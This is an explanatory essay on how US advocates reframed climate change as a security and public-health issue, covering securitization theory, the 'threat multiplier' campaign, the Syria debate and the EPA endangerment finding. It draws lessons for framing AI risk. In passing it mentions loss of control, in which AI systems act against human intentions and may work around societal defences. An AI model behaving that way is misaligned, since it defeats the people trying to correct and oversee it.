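# Climate change recast as a security and public-health issue, and what that record shows for AI risk

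## What it means to reframe an issue, and how to judge whether it worked

For a long time, governments and campaigners treated climate change mainly as an environmental problem, a matter for environment ministries and conservation groups. From 2007 onward, advocates and officials, most visibly in the United States, also began to present it as a threat to national security and public health. They hoped to reach people who had not responded to environmental appeals. Since 2023, people worried about the risks of artificial intelligence have recast those risks in the same two ways.

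"AI risk" here covers a wide range of harms. It includes misuse, such as using a model to break into computer networks or to get help making a pathogen, and harm to ordinary users, such as a teenager who confides in a chatbot. It also includes loss of control, in which advanced AI systems act against human intentions and nobody can correct them. Much of the argument concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. People who want governments to act on these risks look to climate because the two problems seem similar in structure, although published comparisons disagree about how similar they are. Both cross borders and are by-products of something profitable. In both, the worst of the predicted harm lies ahead, so advocates have to persuade people before it arrives. Climate advocates also started about fifteen years earlier, and their reframings have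 already been through several changes of government.

### Frames and frame bridging

A frame presents an issue by emphasizing one aspect of it, which suggests who should care and what they should do. Ryan and Gamson, in *Are Frames Enough?*, call it a "thought organizer" that highlights some facts and leaves out others. The idea comes from the sociologist Erving Goffman. In the 1980s, researchers studying social movements adapted it to describe how activists deliberately frame issues to win recruits and resources.

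Much of their vocabulary goes back to *Frame Alignment Processes, Micromobilization, and Movement Participation* (Snow, Rochford and colleagues, 1986), which drew on fieldwork in two religious movements, the peace movement and several neighbourhood movements. The paper attributed people's participation to alignment, which means linking a person's outlook to a movement's so that the two are "congruent and complementary" (quoted in Snow and Benford, 2000). It described four ways of doing this, of which frame bridging matters most for climate and AI.

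*Framing Processes and Social Movements* (Benford and Snow, 2000) defines bridging as linking two or more frames that agree in their ideas but have no organizational connection. In practice, a movement ties its issue to a concern that another group already holds, so that the group joins in. For example, a campaigner who wants lower emissions and a naval officer who wants piers that will still work in 2050 can cooperate without either giving up a belief. The campaigner only has to show the officer that rising seas will flood the piers. Similarly, officials who guard against biological weapons already worry that someone with modest training might make a dangerous pathogen. A researcher who shows them that a chatbot can supply some of the missing expertise has linked AI risk to that worry, and the officials don't need an opinion on whether AI will one day outsmart its developers.

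Benford and Snow suspect that bridging is among the most common framing strategies, though they found little systematic study of it. They cite a West German campaign of the late 1980s against the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. Its organizers linked their cause to those of peace, ecology, women's, neighbourhood and labour groups. Gerhards and Rucht, who studied the campaign, proposed that a frame covering more problems can reach more groups, but only to the extent that people can plausibly connect the problems. The speaker also matters. Peace groups in the nuclear disarmament movement featured former defence insiders as speakers, including Admiral Eugene Carroll and Daniel Ellsberg, to make their claims more believable.

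Reframing an issue to win new allies has a drawback, because they bring their own ideas about the remedy. Benford and Snow report some evidence that the way a movement diagnoses a problem narrows the range of solutions that seem reasonable. A naval officer who accepts that the sea will flood a pier may simply conclude that the navy should raise the pier. Movements that broaden their aims to include an ally's concerns have also had internal disputes over purity and turf. A more alarming frame also doesn't always work better. In the disarmament movement, talk of the severity and urgency of the nuclear danger weakened activists' sense that they could do anything about it, and they relied on duty as a reason to continue.

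### Securitization

Calling something a matter of national security is a special case of reframing, because governments claim powers in the name of security that they do not claim elsewhere. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, of what scholars call the Copenhagen School, set out the standard theory in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. They use the term "securitization" for presenting an issue as a security threat in order to justify urgent or exceptional measures. They drew on the philosopher J. L. Austin's observation that some utterances, such as naming a ship, are acts. An official who declares a security threat also performs an act, whatever the true size of the danger. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), an explainer on the theory, illustrates this by comparing road accidents with terrorism. Road accidents kill many more people each year, yet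 societies accept them as a given, while governments have answered terrorism with mass surveillance and war.

An analyst who applies the theory identifies four things. The first is the speaker, or "securitizing actor", who is usually a minister, a general or someone else with standing. The second is the "referent object", the thing whose survival the speaker says is at stake. This is most often the state, but it can be an industry, a religious community or the planet's climate. The third is the audience that has to accept the claim, which may be the public or a much smaller circle of politicians and officers. The fourth is the set of measures that go beyond what the normal rules would allow. Until the audience agrees, Buzan and his co-authors speak only of a "securitizing move". A senator who declares that AI threatens the nation's survival has made such a move, but the process goes no further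 if colleagues don't accept the claim.

Floyd, in *Security and the Environment*, does not require the audience's assent for a reframing to succeed. She looks instead for a change in behaviour that the relevant actor justifies by pointing to the threat. If practice matches the rhetoric, she infers that the speaker meant to protect what was said to be threatened; if it doesn't, she suspects that the speaker benefited instead, perhaps by keeping a budget or finding a new reason to exist. She reads US environmental security under President Clinton in the second way, since officials invoked a grave threat to the American people but did not act to match. Under George W. Bush, the subject nearly disappeared from the agenda.

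The Copenhagen authors mostly regard securitization as bad because it takes issues out of open debate, though they grant that it is tactically attractive to anyone seeking attention for the environment. Some critics reply that the climate crisis is grave enough to warrant it. In his 1995 essay *Securitization and Desecuritization*, Wæver gave reasons for caution that apply to AI as much as to climate. Power holders can securitize an issue to gain control of it. The word "security" has also long been associated with states defending themselves against other states, so officials who adopt it tend to turn to defence and central government, and to look for the danger abroad rather than in their own country's part in causing it.

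Much security talk does not meet the strict definition. Someone who calls climate change a threat multiplier, meaning that it makes existing dangers worse without being their sole cause, is not claiming that it will destroy the nation. To handle such cases, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish threat language from risk language. Speakers using threat language describe a direct danger to survival, often with a named adversary, and ask for exceptional measures such as secrecy. Speakers using risk language describe conditions that could lead to harm and ask for precautions such as safety margins and monitoring. In normal politics, people weigh the issue against other goods.

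Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells coded twenty-five American texts on AI from government bodies, technical organizations and the press. They found both languages in the government's documents, with the language of risk dominant in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Because the sample is small and they chose the texts themselves, it can show that both languages exist but not how common each is. Perhaps more important, they found that technical and scientific organizations tended to describe humanity as in danger, while government bodies spoke more of the nation. If the danger is to the nation, a rival's progress in AI is the threat and building faster is a defence, but if it is to humanity, building faster may itself be the threat.

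### Mitigation and adaptation

The naval officer's pier illustrates a division throughout climate policy between mitigation, which acts against the cause of a problem, and adaptation, which helps withstand its effects. Disaster Risk Gateway's *(Climate Change) Mitigation* gives the definition used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. It defines mitigation as a human intervention to reduce emissions of greenhouse gases or to enhance the "sinks", such as forests, that absorb those gases. The IPCC defines adaptation as adjustment to the actual or expected climate to moderate harm or exploit opportunities. Raising a runway above flood level is adaptation, and the US military calls it resilience.

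A frame can win adaptation without mitigation because adaptation is often politically easier. A base commander can ask for a higher runway out of the defence budget, and the base gets the benefit. Cutting emissions means changing how a whole economy makes electricity and moves goods, at a cost to particular industries and for a benefit the entire world shares. A legislator who doubts that people are warming the planet can also still vote to protect a runway from flooding. The health frame has the same weakness, since a city can open cooling centres for heatwaves without closing any coal plants.

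AI policy has no settled equivalents of the terms "mitigation" and "adaptation", but the same distinction applies. Limits on how companies train or release frontier models address the cause of the risk. Better-defended networks and the screening of synthetic DNA orders help a society withstand misuse. These defences would probably help less against loss of control, because the AI system itself may work around them.

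### Three tests

Whether a reframing "worked" depends on what one measures, and three tests serve for both climate and AI.

Durability is how far a frame survives a change of government. An observer has to judge it separately for wording, offices, budgets and laws, because some are harder to undo than others. A new US president can drop a phrase from a strategy document almost at once. Closing an office takes a reorganization, and much of the money comes up for renewal every year. Repealing a statute normally requires both chambers of Congress. An observer who checks only the wording will miss frames that survive in law after the phrase is dropped, and will count frames as surviving when they have lost their offices or funding.

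Partisan capture takes two forms. In sorting, one party becomes identified with the issue, and the other party's supporters turn against the issue in response to party cues, which are signals from their leaders about what position to take. In redirection, a party keeps the frame's language but uses it to promote a different policy. Sorting shows up in votes and polls, but redirection is harder to detect because counting how often officials use the frame's language would make the reframing look successful.

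Policy payoff means the laws, spending and rules that one can reasonably credit to a frame, compared with what its advocates wanted. The comparison is essential because a frame may produce useful policies that its advocates didn't ask for, such as higher sea walls when they wanted lower emissions.

An invented case shows how the verdicts can differ. Engineers in a small country fear that its old dams will fail. The environment ministry has ignored them for years, so they start to speak of "water security" and recruit two retired generals. The government writes dam failure into its defence strategy, opens an office, and passes a law that pays for sirens and flood walls at the twelve army bases downstream. The other party then wins an election and keeps all of it, because the bases employ many of its voters. The frame does very well on durability but badly on payoff, because the engineers wanted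 the dams rebuilt and none has been. If the new defence minister then cites water security to justify a garrison on a river that the neighbouring country also claims, the engineers will hear their phrase more often than ever, but used for a different purpose.

The reverse could happen too. If the first government had rebuilt the dams and the next one had removed "water security" from every document, the frame would have failed as a change in wording, but the rebuilt dams would still be there.

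### Did the frame cause the policy?

Even the sirens may not have resulted from the generals' involvement. The army may have asked for them years before, with "water security" serving as a convenient heading for the request, or a dam burst abroad that spring may have frightened people into action. A policy adopted after an issue is reframed may have been adopted for other reasons, and this attribution problem affects every claim about what reframing achieved.

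Researchers who study movements rarely treat framing as a sufficient explanation for their outcomes. Snow and Cress (2000), who analysed 15 campaigns in eight US cities, considered it alongside organization, tactics and political context. Power can also determine which frames succeed. Benford and Snow cite a study of the US civil rights movement in which Valocchi attributed the success of the "rights" frame less to its cultural appeal than to who controlled funding and which organizations political elites favoured or repressed. A frame may therefore seem effective because powerful people had already chosen it. Officials can also have their own reasons for choosing a frame. Wæver observed that after 1989 security establishments took up non-military dangers partly to stay relevant.

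Floyd's criterion, changed behaviour that the actor justifies by the threat, is a sensible starting point because it excludes cases where officials adopted the words and did nothing. It is not sufficient, because officials give the justification they expect to succeed, which may not be their actual reason. Comparison gives better evidence, for instance when a measure is adopted where advocates used the frame but not in similar places where they did not. The content of the measure can also indicate the motive. If a defence ministry pays to raise a runway on a flood-prone base, military need is a likely motive. A tax credit for solar panels is weaker evidence of a security motive, even if its sponsors mentioned the armed forces in every speech, because panel makers and householders who want lower bills would have backed it anyway.

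## How climate change became a national-security issue, 1989 to 2010

Foreign-policy writers began to call environmental damage a security problem as the Cold War ended. In *On the Threshold*, a survey of the new field, the University of Toronto political scientist Homer-Dixon (1991) wrote that the fading superpower confrontation had left room for other subjects. The hot, dry North American summer of 1988 had also made people notice the climate. Meanwhile scientists had stopped assuming that the atmosphere would absorb human interference smoothly, partly because researchers had found a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

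The best-known statement of the new view was "Redefining Security", a 1989 article by Jessica Tuchman Mathews, a former National Security Council staff member. *Reading Old Magazines* (2009), a retrospective from the Washington think tank CNAS, summarizes how Mathews traced a path from felled forests to poor soils, bad harvests and political instability. She wanted the United States to lead environmental negotiations and to reform its State Department accordingly. Congress soon gave the idea some funding by adopting a $200 million proposal from Senator Sam Nunn to use military facilities for environmental monitoring and research.

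### Deudney's objection

Daniel Deudney, a political scientist then at Princeton, made the opposing case in a 1990 article, "The Case Against Linking Environmental Degradation and National Security", and in a shorter version the following year. He accepted that ecological decay was serious but argued that it had little in common with organized violence, the traditional concern of national security. An enemy intends to do harm, whereas almost nobody sets out to damage the environment. The damage does not follow national borders, and the polluter and the victim often live in the same country. Disease and earthquakes also kill people, and Deudney argued that calling every such harm a security threat would make the term useless.

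He also thought military organizations were poorly suited to environmental repair, because they are secretive, centralized and far removed from everyday life. Citizens cannot delegate this work as they delegate defence, since it depends on how they build houses, farm land and treat waste.

Advocates hoped to create the kind of urgency people feel in war, but Deudney doubted that it would last long enough. He argued that people roused to meet a crisis expect it to end, and that a "cycle of arousal and somnolence" would not give them permanent new habits. He also argued that governments choose badly when they hurry. His example was the American response to the energy crisis of the 1970s, which included an ill-fated programme to make synthetic fuels.

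His objection to nationalism has probably aged best. National feeling depends on telling friend from foe, but he wrote that with the environment, "we" are the enemy. Americans who learned to see pollution as a security threat might resent deforestation in Brazil more than their own country's environmental record. That would make international agreements harder to reach and distract Americans from problems at home. In an extreme case, a government might use a neighbour's environmental damage as a reason to intervene.

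Deudney also predicted that scarcity would cause few wars between states. Countries can buy raw materials more cheaply than they can seize them. Neighbours who share a river build expensive dams that either could destroy, which gives both a reason to keep the peace. A society ruined by environmental damage would lack the means to invade another.

### The replies

Peter Gleick, a water specialist, replied in 1991 with "Environment and Security: The Clear Connections". According to CNAS, he argued that states have long fought over resources, attacked them and used them as leverage. Turkey, for instance, had used its control of the Euphrates to discourage Syria from supporting separatists. But most of these cases involve a government using a resource deliberately, and Deudney had not denied that this happens. Only the last of Gleick's four categories, the disruption of "environmental services",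 covers something like global warming.

Homer-Dixon had a better answer. He set aside the broad word "security" and asked a narrower question: whether environmental change contributes to violence, especially inside poor countries. He then helped lead a three-year project on this with thirty researchers from ten countries. In *Environmental Scarcities and Violent Conflict* (1994), which reported the results, he largely conceded Deudney's point about wars between states. Of twelve twentieth-century resource conflicts on a list he consulted, ten had involved oil or minerals. But he found substantial evidence that scarcity drives people to move and that their arrival sets off ethnic clashes, and partial support for a link to insurgency.

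The researchers chose cases in which scarcity and violence already seemed to go together, a limitation that later affected the argument about climate too. They could study how scarcity might lead to violence, but not how often it passes without violence. Homer-Dixon also ranked climate change well below the loss of cropland, forests, water and fish as a source of turmoil in the coming decades. He expected any effect it did have to combine with older pressures that had already weakened a society. The term for this idea, "threat multiplier", appeared thirteen years later.

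US officials took an interest in Homer-Dixon's work for a while. *In Defense of Environment and Security Research*, a 2002 essay by Matthew, recounts that Vice President Gore invited Homer-Dixon to the White House twice. The State Department sent every US embassy a copy of an article by journalist Robert Kaplan, who had drawn on Homer-Dixon's work to predict spreading anarchy. By 2002, many security specialists were backing away from the subject. The September 11 attacks had changed priorities and the Bush administration cared less about the environment, but Matthew thought doubts about the research itself may have mattered most.

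Marc Levy, another Princeton sceptic, questioned the value of the security label in a 1995 article. According to The Wilson Quarterly's summary, *A Greening of National Security?*, he accepted that catastrophic warming and ozone loss came close to being direct threats to the United States. But he argued that calling them security threats would change neither the analysis nor the remedy, and that the alarm might draw attention to the cost of acting. He suggested that the United States had dealt so well with ozone depletion partly because people saw it as a public-health and chemical-hazard problem.

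### A phrase for generals

Sherri Goodman, who revived the subject in 2006, had come to it through defence. She had worked for Nunn on the Senate Armed Services Committee, and from 1993 to 2001 she was the Pentagon official responsible for environmental security. Much of that job was cleaning up closed bases. She then became general counsel of CNA, a nonprofit that analyses military operations.

Goodman recruited eleven retired generals and admirals to a Military Advisory Board, largely by telephoning people she knew. BuzzFeed News' 2015 profile *Meet The Woman Whose Two-Word Catchphrase Made the Military Care About Climate* describes what followed, mostly from Goodman's account. Many members had never thought much about climate change, and some doubted that industry was warming the planet. She asked them to look at the evidence even if they were sceptical. For about a year they met scientists,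 intelligence officials and doubters, and they treated climate change like any other risk to the country instead of arguing over who was to blame. At some point Goodman proposed the term "threat multiplier", which "stuck".

The phrase echoed "force multiplier", the military's term for something that lets the same number of troops achieve more, such as satellite navigation. Its claim was also modest, since an officer could accept that drought makes a fragile country more dangerous without believing that drought starts wars or that Americans should drive less. This was frame bridging as Benford and Snow describe it, because the officers already worried about failed states and vulnerable bases. David Titley, a retired admiral who joined the board later, explained the navy's interest by saying, "We tend to float things at sea level." Diego Garcia, an island base that supported the war in Afghanistan,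 stands only a few feet above the sea.

The board released *National Security and the Threat of Climate Change* in April 2007. According to CNA's summary, the officers called climate change a serious threat to national security and a threat multiplier in some of the world's most volatile regions. They expected it to strain stable regions too, for example by putting pressure on the United States and Europe to accept refugees. They also tied it to dependence on foreign oil, quoting President Bush's State of the Union address from that January. The study looked 30 to 40 years ahead, which is how long the armed forces take to develop new capabilities. This partly answers Deudney's point about impatience, because military planners have to think decades ahead even though the public may lose interest in a slow danger.

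Three of the board's five recommendations concerned defence: planners should write climate change into national-security strategy, and the Pentagon should use energy more efficiently and find out which bases rising seas and storms would damage. Another was to help poorer countries cope. The other, on mitigation, was for the United States to take a stronger part, at home and abroad, in stabilizing the climate. A month later, the Wilson Center's *National Security and the Threat of Climate Change* (2007) summarized the recommendations in one sentence, which mentioned defining climate change as a security threat and integrating its consequences into military planning but did not mention cutting emissions.

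It is hard to say how much the phrase itself achieved. In 2003 one of the Pentagon's think tanks produced a much more alarming document, a scenario of climate catastrophe, and officials quickly played it down. The more modest version had more success, but it also appeared at a more favourable time. In 2007 Al Gore's film had just made warming a national subject, Democrats had taken control of Congress, and Arctic sea ice shrank to a record low. Levy, who had been sceptical in 1995, gave Goodman and the board considerable credit when BuzzFeed News interviewed him twenty years later. He called it "a crucial innovation to have military leaders saying this", which suggests that the speakers mattered at least as much as the words.

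### The Security Council and the Pentagon

Britain took the argument to the United Nations on 17 April 2007, the day after the board's release. Its foreign secretary, Margaret Beckett, chaired the Security Council's first debate on climate change. More than 50 delegations spoke. The United Nations' *Security Council Holds First-Ever Debate on Impact of Climate Change* (2007) records her warnings of mass migration and of competition for food, water and energy. She also tried to avoid the problem Deudney had described by calling the issue one of "our collective security" rather than narrow national security.

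Many developing countries objected, mostly to the Council as the forum rather than to the science. China's representative acknowledged that climate change might have security implications but said it was essentially an issue of sustainable development, which the Council lacked the expertise to handle. Pakistan, speaking for the developing countries of the Group of 77, accused the Council of encroaching on the work of bodies in which every state has a seat. They were partly concerned about who would have to pay. China wanted to keep to the existing climate treaties, which require rich countries to cut emissions first, because the Council has no such rule.

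The Pacific islands took the other side. Speaking for them, Papua New Guinea's representative said climate change threatened small islands no less than guns and bombs threatened large nations. They wanted the Council to keep the subject under review and press every country to do its share. They meant literally that climate change threatened their survival, and a phrase like "threat multiplier" understated the danger.

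Britain had made what securitization theory calls a securitizing move, but only part of the audience accepted it. When the Council returned to the subject in 2011, it agreed on a statement that climate change could "in the long-run, aggravate certain existing threats", the United Nations reported. China, Russia and others kept objecting, according to Security Council Report's *The Security Council and Climate Change*.

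Senators John Warner, a Republican, and Hillary Clinton, a Democrat, put a clause into the National Defense Authorization Act for 2008, the annual defence policy law. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Defense Department Says Climate Change is a Significant Threat to National Security* (2010), the clause required the Pentagon to consider the effects of climate change on its facilities, capabilities and missions. This matched what the officers had asked for on military planning, but the clause did not address emissions.

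The first result was meagre. The National Defense Strategy of June 2008 listed "climatic" among several physical pressures that could combine with social and technological change "to create greater uncertainty", as New Security Beat quoted it. CNAS counted two mentions of climate change and judged the treatment reasonable but perfunctory. It also noticed discomfort, particularly in the ground forces, with treating such a challenge as a security threat.

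The Quadrennial Defense Review of February 2010, a broad statement of strategy that the Pentagon then produced every four years, went further. It was the first such review to address climate change directly as a security matter. It listed climate among the trends whose interplay "may spark or exacerbate future conflicts", as quoted by the American Security Project, and elsewhere described it as an accelerant of instability. Robert Gates was defence secretary for both documents, and the Warner-Clinton clause was already law when the first came out. The main difference was the president, since Barack Obama wanted climate legislation and George W. Bush had not. The law therefore probably guaranteed that the subject would appear, while the administration's preferences determined how prominently.

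### From drought to violence

All these documents rest on a causal claim that Homer-Dixon set out in an early form in 1991. In his account, environmental damage in a poor country reduces harvests and weakens the economy. People then leave their homes, and the institutions that keep order come under strain. These effects may lead to disputes between countries, ethnic clashes or insurgency.

Each step from drought to uprising depends on something besides the weather. A farmer with working irrigation may still bring in a crop during a drought. If the crop fails, savings or food aid can keep the family on the land. Those who move to a city may find work there. If they don't, they are usually too poor and too few to organize. Homer-Dixon observed that unless a state backs them, migration is "less likely to produce violence than silent misery and death". An uprising also requires a grievance, people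 able to organize around it, and a government that is too weak to contain them or makes matters worse by repression.

A drought can ruin a harvest, a ruined harvest can displace people, displacement can cause unrest, and unrest can become armed conflict. If each step had an even chance of following the one before, only one drought in sixteen would end in armed conflict. In real life the chances are not independent, because a government that fails to deliver food aid is likely to fail at policing too. Droughts should therefore produce violence rarely overall but much more often in badly governed countries.

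In Homer-Dixon's account of the Senegal River valley, drought began a chain of events that ended in ethnic violence, but a land grab and a long history of racism were the main causes. After a serious drought in the 1970s, governments in the region planned dams to control the river, and the prospect of irrigation raised the price of land along it. The white Moorish elite in Mauritania then rewrote the land law to strip black Mauritanians of their rights to the riverbank. In 1989 a killing of Senegalese farmers set off ethnic violence that left several hundred people dead, and Mauritania expelled some 70,000 of its black citizens.

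### The dispute over Syria

Syria's civil war, which grew out of protests in March 2011, became the standard example of a climate-related conflict. Kelley, Mohtadi and colleagues (2015) made the argument most fully in *Climate Change in the Fertile Crescent and Implications of the Recent Syrian Drought*. The drought of 2007 to 2010 was the region's worst since measurements began. Comparing weather records with climate models, they concluded that human influence had made a three-year drought of that severity two to three times more likely. Harvests collapsed in the northeast, and as many as 1.5 million people moved to the edges of cities that had already taken in refugees from Iraq. The researchers connected the unrest to these neglected settlements. They also blamed the Syrian government, whose farming policies had used up groundwater that might have helped farmers survive the drought.

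Selby, Dahi and colleagues (2017), in *Climate Change and the Syrian Civil War Revisited*, examined the same steps and rejected each one. They found no reliable evidence that human-caused warming had contributed to the drought. They considered the figure of 1.5 million migrants far too high and preferred an estimate of 40,000 to 60,000 families. The government had also cut fuel and fertilizer subsidies in those years, so some farmers would have given up even with good rain. They also found no solid evidence that the migrants had helped cause the war.

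Kelley and his colleagues replied in the same journal that they had called climate a contributing factor, not the cause. This is fair, but it makes the claim hard to test, since almost anything that hurt Syrians before 2011 could count as a contributing factor. Climate scientists can study the first step, from warming to drought, with data and models. The step from migration to protest matters more for the security argument, but Kelley and his colleagues had inferred this link without direct evidence of who had joined the first demonstrations.

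A single war probably can't settle whether climate affects armed conflict. For *Climate as a Risk Factor for Armed Conflict* (2019), Mach, Kraan and colleagues interviewed eleven experts separately, then brought them together to find out what they could agree on about conflict in general. The group included Marshall Burke and Halvard Buhaug, who had disagreed in print about whether warming raises the risk of civil war in Africa. All the experts agreed that climate has affected armed conflict within countries. Their best estimates of the share of conflict risk that climate had influenced over the past century ranged from 3 to 20 percent. They judged poverty and weak government to be much more important.

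The experts expected the influence to grow. They put the chance that climate change would substantially increase conflict risk at 13 percent with two degrees Celsius of warming above pre-industrial levels, and at 26 percent with four degrees. These figures are the judgements of a small panel, but they support the cautious wording of 2007 better than they support talk of "climate wars", and they suggest that most of the danger lies in the future.

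### What "multiplier" gained and cost

The phrase "threat multiplier" gained support mostly because it was hedged. Sceptical officers could sign a document that blamed no one, and senators from both parties could vote for a clause that only called for planning. In *It's Time We Think beyond "Threat Multiplier" to Address Climate and Security* (2020), the political scientist Joshua Busby adds that people use the phrase to avoid the charge of environmental determinism, the belief that climate causes conflict by itself. The hedge also protected the claim from refutation. Even if Selby and colleagues are right about every step in Syria, a defence planner can still say that climate change multiplies threats elsewhere. Later experiments tested whether the security frame also persuaded the wider public.

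Retellings sometimes dropped the hedge. The BuzzFeed profile of Goodman explains the phrase carefully, but also states that drought tied to global warming "had sparked war in Darfur". Critics worried that such stories excused governments. Murabit and Bucken (2019) insisted that climate change did not cause the wars in Syria or Sudan and that nobody should use it to "duck responsibility" for them. Their concern has some merit, because a president who has fired on his own citizens can use a drought to deflect blame.

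Busby complains that by 2020 the phrase had served its purpose and was holding back more useful work. It established that a link exists, but not which dangers climate multiplies or by how much. He asks what analysts can tell a government to do if they can say only that bad things go together. To be more specific, he and Nina von Uexkull, who had sat on Mach's panel, looked for countries with a recent history of conflict, a large share of workers in farming, and groups shut out of political power. They found twenty that were perennially at risk, many in the Sahel, and eleven of these had severe water shortages in late 2018 and early 2019. Busby calls the measure crude, but an aid agency can use it to decide where to send food or income support first.

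His suggestions also show the phrase's main drawback for people who wanted lower emissions. It leaves a government free to reduce the danger by working on poverty and political exclusion, without cutting emissions. Harrington, who studied Britain's part in spreading the idea, finds that its flexible framing led mainly to adaptation and resilience policies. American defence laws after 2010 also focused largely on adaptation and resilience.

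The phrase did not remove the need for an opponent either. In a 2024 interview with Putz, in *Threat Multiplier*, Goodman compared world politics to a game of chess in which China is the opponent and climate change is reshaping the board. She spoke of China's dams, its fishing off Africa and its hold on the minerals used in batteries, and presented help for Pacific islands partly as a way to counter Chinese influence. This is a sensible way to interest military officers in climate change, but it treats China as an opponent when any limit on warming requires the cooperation of the world's largest emitter. Deudney had feared roughly this in 1990.

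## How climate change became a public-health issue, 2007 to 2015

On 2 April 2007, two weeks before the retired officers released their report, the US Supreme Court issued a ruling that led the federal government to treat climate change as a danger to public health. Over the same years, doctors and communication researchers tried to persuade the public to see it that way. The two efforts are easy to confuse because both used the phrase "public health". Lawyers used it because Congress had put it in the Clean Air Act decades earlier, and a federal agency that found greenhouse gases endangered public health would have to limit them. Doctors and researchers used it, with no legal effect, because they hoped it would move people.

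### A petition about car exhaust

In 1999 the International Center for Technology Assessment and 18 other organizations petitioned the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to limit greenhouse gases from new cars and trucks. They relied on section 202(a) of the Clean Air Act, which requires the EPA administrator to set standards for any air pollutant from new vehicles that, in the administrator's judgement, contributes to air pollution that may "reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or ...". Congress adopted this wording in 1977, probably without global warming in mind.

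In 2003, EPA refused to regulate carbon dioxide. Its officials argued that carbon dioxide was not an "air pollutant" under the Clean Air Act, and that regulating it would be unwise even if it were. They cited scientific uncertainty, existing voluntary programmes, and the risk of weakening the president's position in talks with developing countries. Massachusetts and eleven other states joined the legal challenge to this refusal, and the Supreme Court decided the case in 2007 as *Massachusetts v. EPA*.

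At least one of the challengers had to show an injury of its own. Massachusetts argued that rising seas had begun to cover its coast, much of which the state owned, and did not rely on harm to its residents' health. The Court accepted the property damage as an injury and ruled on the merits, in a case that led to a federal health finding. Chief Justice John Roberts dissented, calling the evidence of lost land "pure conjecture." He thought the problem belonged to Congress and the president.

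The Court ruled against EPA by five votes to four. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for the majority that greenhouse gases easily fit the Act's definition of an air pollutant, which covers any physical or chemical substance that enters the outdoor air. He rejected the agency's policy reasons for not regulating the gases because they had nothing to do with whether the gases endanger anyone. If EPA found that they did, it would have to regulate them, though it would keep wide discretion over the timing and content of the rules. It could avoid regulating only by concluding that the gases do not contribute to climate change, or by giving a reasonable explanation for not deciding whether they do, such as profound scientific uncertainty. Justice Scalia (2007), also dissenting, replied that the Act does not restrict the agency's reasons for putting off a judgement.

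The majority did not order EPA to find that greenhouse gases are dangerous, but in practice the agency had little choice. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Supreme Court's First Climate Change Decision*, many people believed at the time that, given the state of the science, no other finding would be legally defensible.

### The endangerment finding

President Bush's EPA sent a draft finding to the White House budget office in December 2007, but the draft never entered review by other agencies, according to a timeline from EPA (2021). President Obama's EPA proposed a finding in April 2009, three months after he took office, and signed the final version on 7 December. As with the Warner-Clinton clause on military planning, the law kept the question open, but when officials answered it depended on a change of president.

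In its *Endangerment and Cause or Contribute Findings for Greenhouse Gases Under Section 202(a)* (2009), EPA considered two separate questions: whether the build-up of six greenhouse gases endangers public health or welfare, and whether new vehicles contribute to that build-up. Cars, trucks, buses and motorcycles produced about 23 percent of American greenhouse-gas emissions and 4 percent of the world's. Critics objected that standards for American vehicles would barely affect global temperatures. EPA replied that the effectiveness of a remedy had no bearing on either question.

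EPA had to use more judgement in deciding the question of danger. In a 1976 case about leaded petrol, a federal appeals court had held that "endanger" means something less than actual harm, and Congress drew on that decision when it revised the Act a year later. EPA therefore weighed how likely each harm was against how severe it would be, so even a small chance of catastrophe could justify a finding.

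Among the health effects, EPA found the clearest support in ground-level ozone, the main ingredient of smog, which builds up in hot, still air. In regions where models showed an increase, warming raised daily peak levels by an average of 2 to 8 parts per billion over the summer. Heat was another major concern. Some commenters argued that milder winters would prevent more deaths than hotter summers would cause. EPA pointed to a study of 50 American cities in which cold snaps raised death rates by 1.6 percent and heat waves by 5.7 percent. But total deaths also depend on how many cold snaps and heat waves occur, and EPA acknowledged that the exact balance was uncertain. It also relied on storms and floods, but put less weight on infectious disease and pollen, where the evidence was weaker.

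None of these harms comes from breathing the gases themselves, and opponents made this their main legal objection to the health finding. They noted that Congress had listed "climate" among the effects on *welfare*, and argued that "health" should cover only harm from direct exposure, such as inhaling a toxin. EPA answered that the ordinary meaning of "public health" includes any sickness or death that air pollution causes, directly or indirectly. It had already treated deaths from landfill-gas explosions as a health effect, although the gas had not poisoned the victims. EPA's reading seems more natural, since a person who dies in a heat wave has plainly suffered harm to health.

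The dispute over direct exposure mattered less than it seemed to, because the Act refers to health *or* welfare. EPA found that greenhouse gases endangered both, and either finding would have required it to regulate. The evidence on welfare, which covers things like crops, property and water supplies, was at least as strong as the evidence on health, especially for rising seas.

The finding obliged EPA to write standards, though it imposed no requirements on industry by itself. EPA's archived web page *Climate Change* dates the rules for cars and light trucks to May 2010 and those for heavy vehicles to August 2011. States and industry groups sued, but the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld both the finding and the car standards in *Coalition for Responsible Regulation, Inc. v. EPA* (2012). The court also confirmed that EPA could find endangerment without first setting a minimum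 level of risk. EPA rescinded the finding in February 2026.

People who wanted to present climate change as a health issue contributed little to this. The petition dated from 1999 and the statutory wording from the 1970s. For the science, EPA relied mainly on assessments by the IPCC, the US Global Change Research Program and the National Research Council. Public opinion had no formal role either, although more than 380,000 people and organizations sent comments on the proposal. About 370,000 of the comments came from mass mailings, and roughly two-thirds of those were in favour.

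### Doctors take up the subject

Medical interest in climate change also began well before 2007. In 1989, the British medical journal *The Lancet* published an editorial on health and the greenhouse effect, possibly the first such article in a health journal, according to the review *Climate Change, Health and Existential Risks to Civilization*. Few specialists followed up at first. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, had no chapter on health. Later reports did, and the chapter grew with each edition, according to *Health in climate change research from 1990 to 2014*.

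Organized campaigning increased in 2008. The World Health Organization devoted World Health Day to climate change, American public-health groups devoted their annual awareness week to it, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention set up a climate programme. In 2009 a commission of *The Lancet* and University College London published "Managing the health effects of climate change". *Climate change and health* (Anstey, 2013) quotes its best-known claim, that climate change is "the biggest global health threat" of the century. Historians cited in *Health and environment from adaptation to adaptivity* regard the report as a turning point.

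This was a much bolder claim than "threat multiplier", and it was a forecast, so nobody could check it against deaths at the time. The commission covered disease, food, water, shelter, extreme weather and migration, and argued that climate change would widen the gap between rich and poor. Much of its discussion of these subjects was about adaptation.

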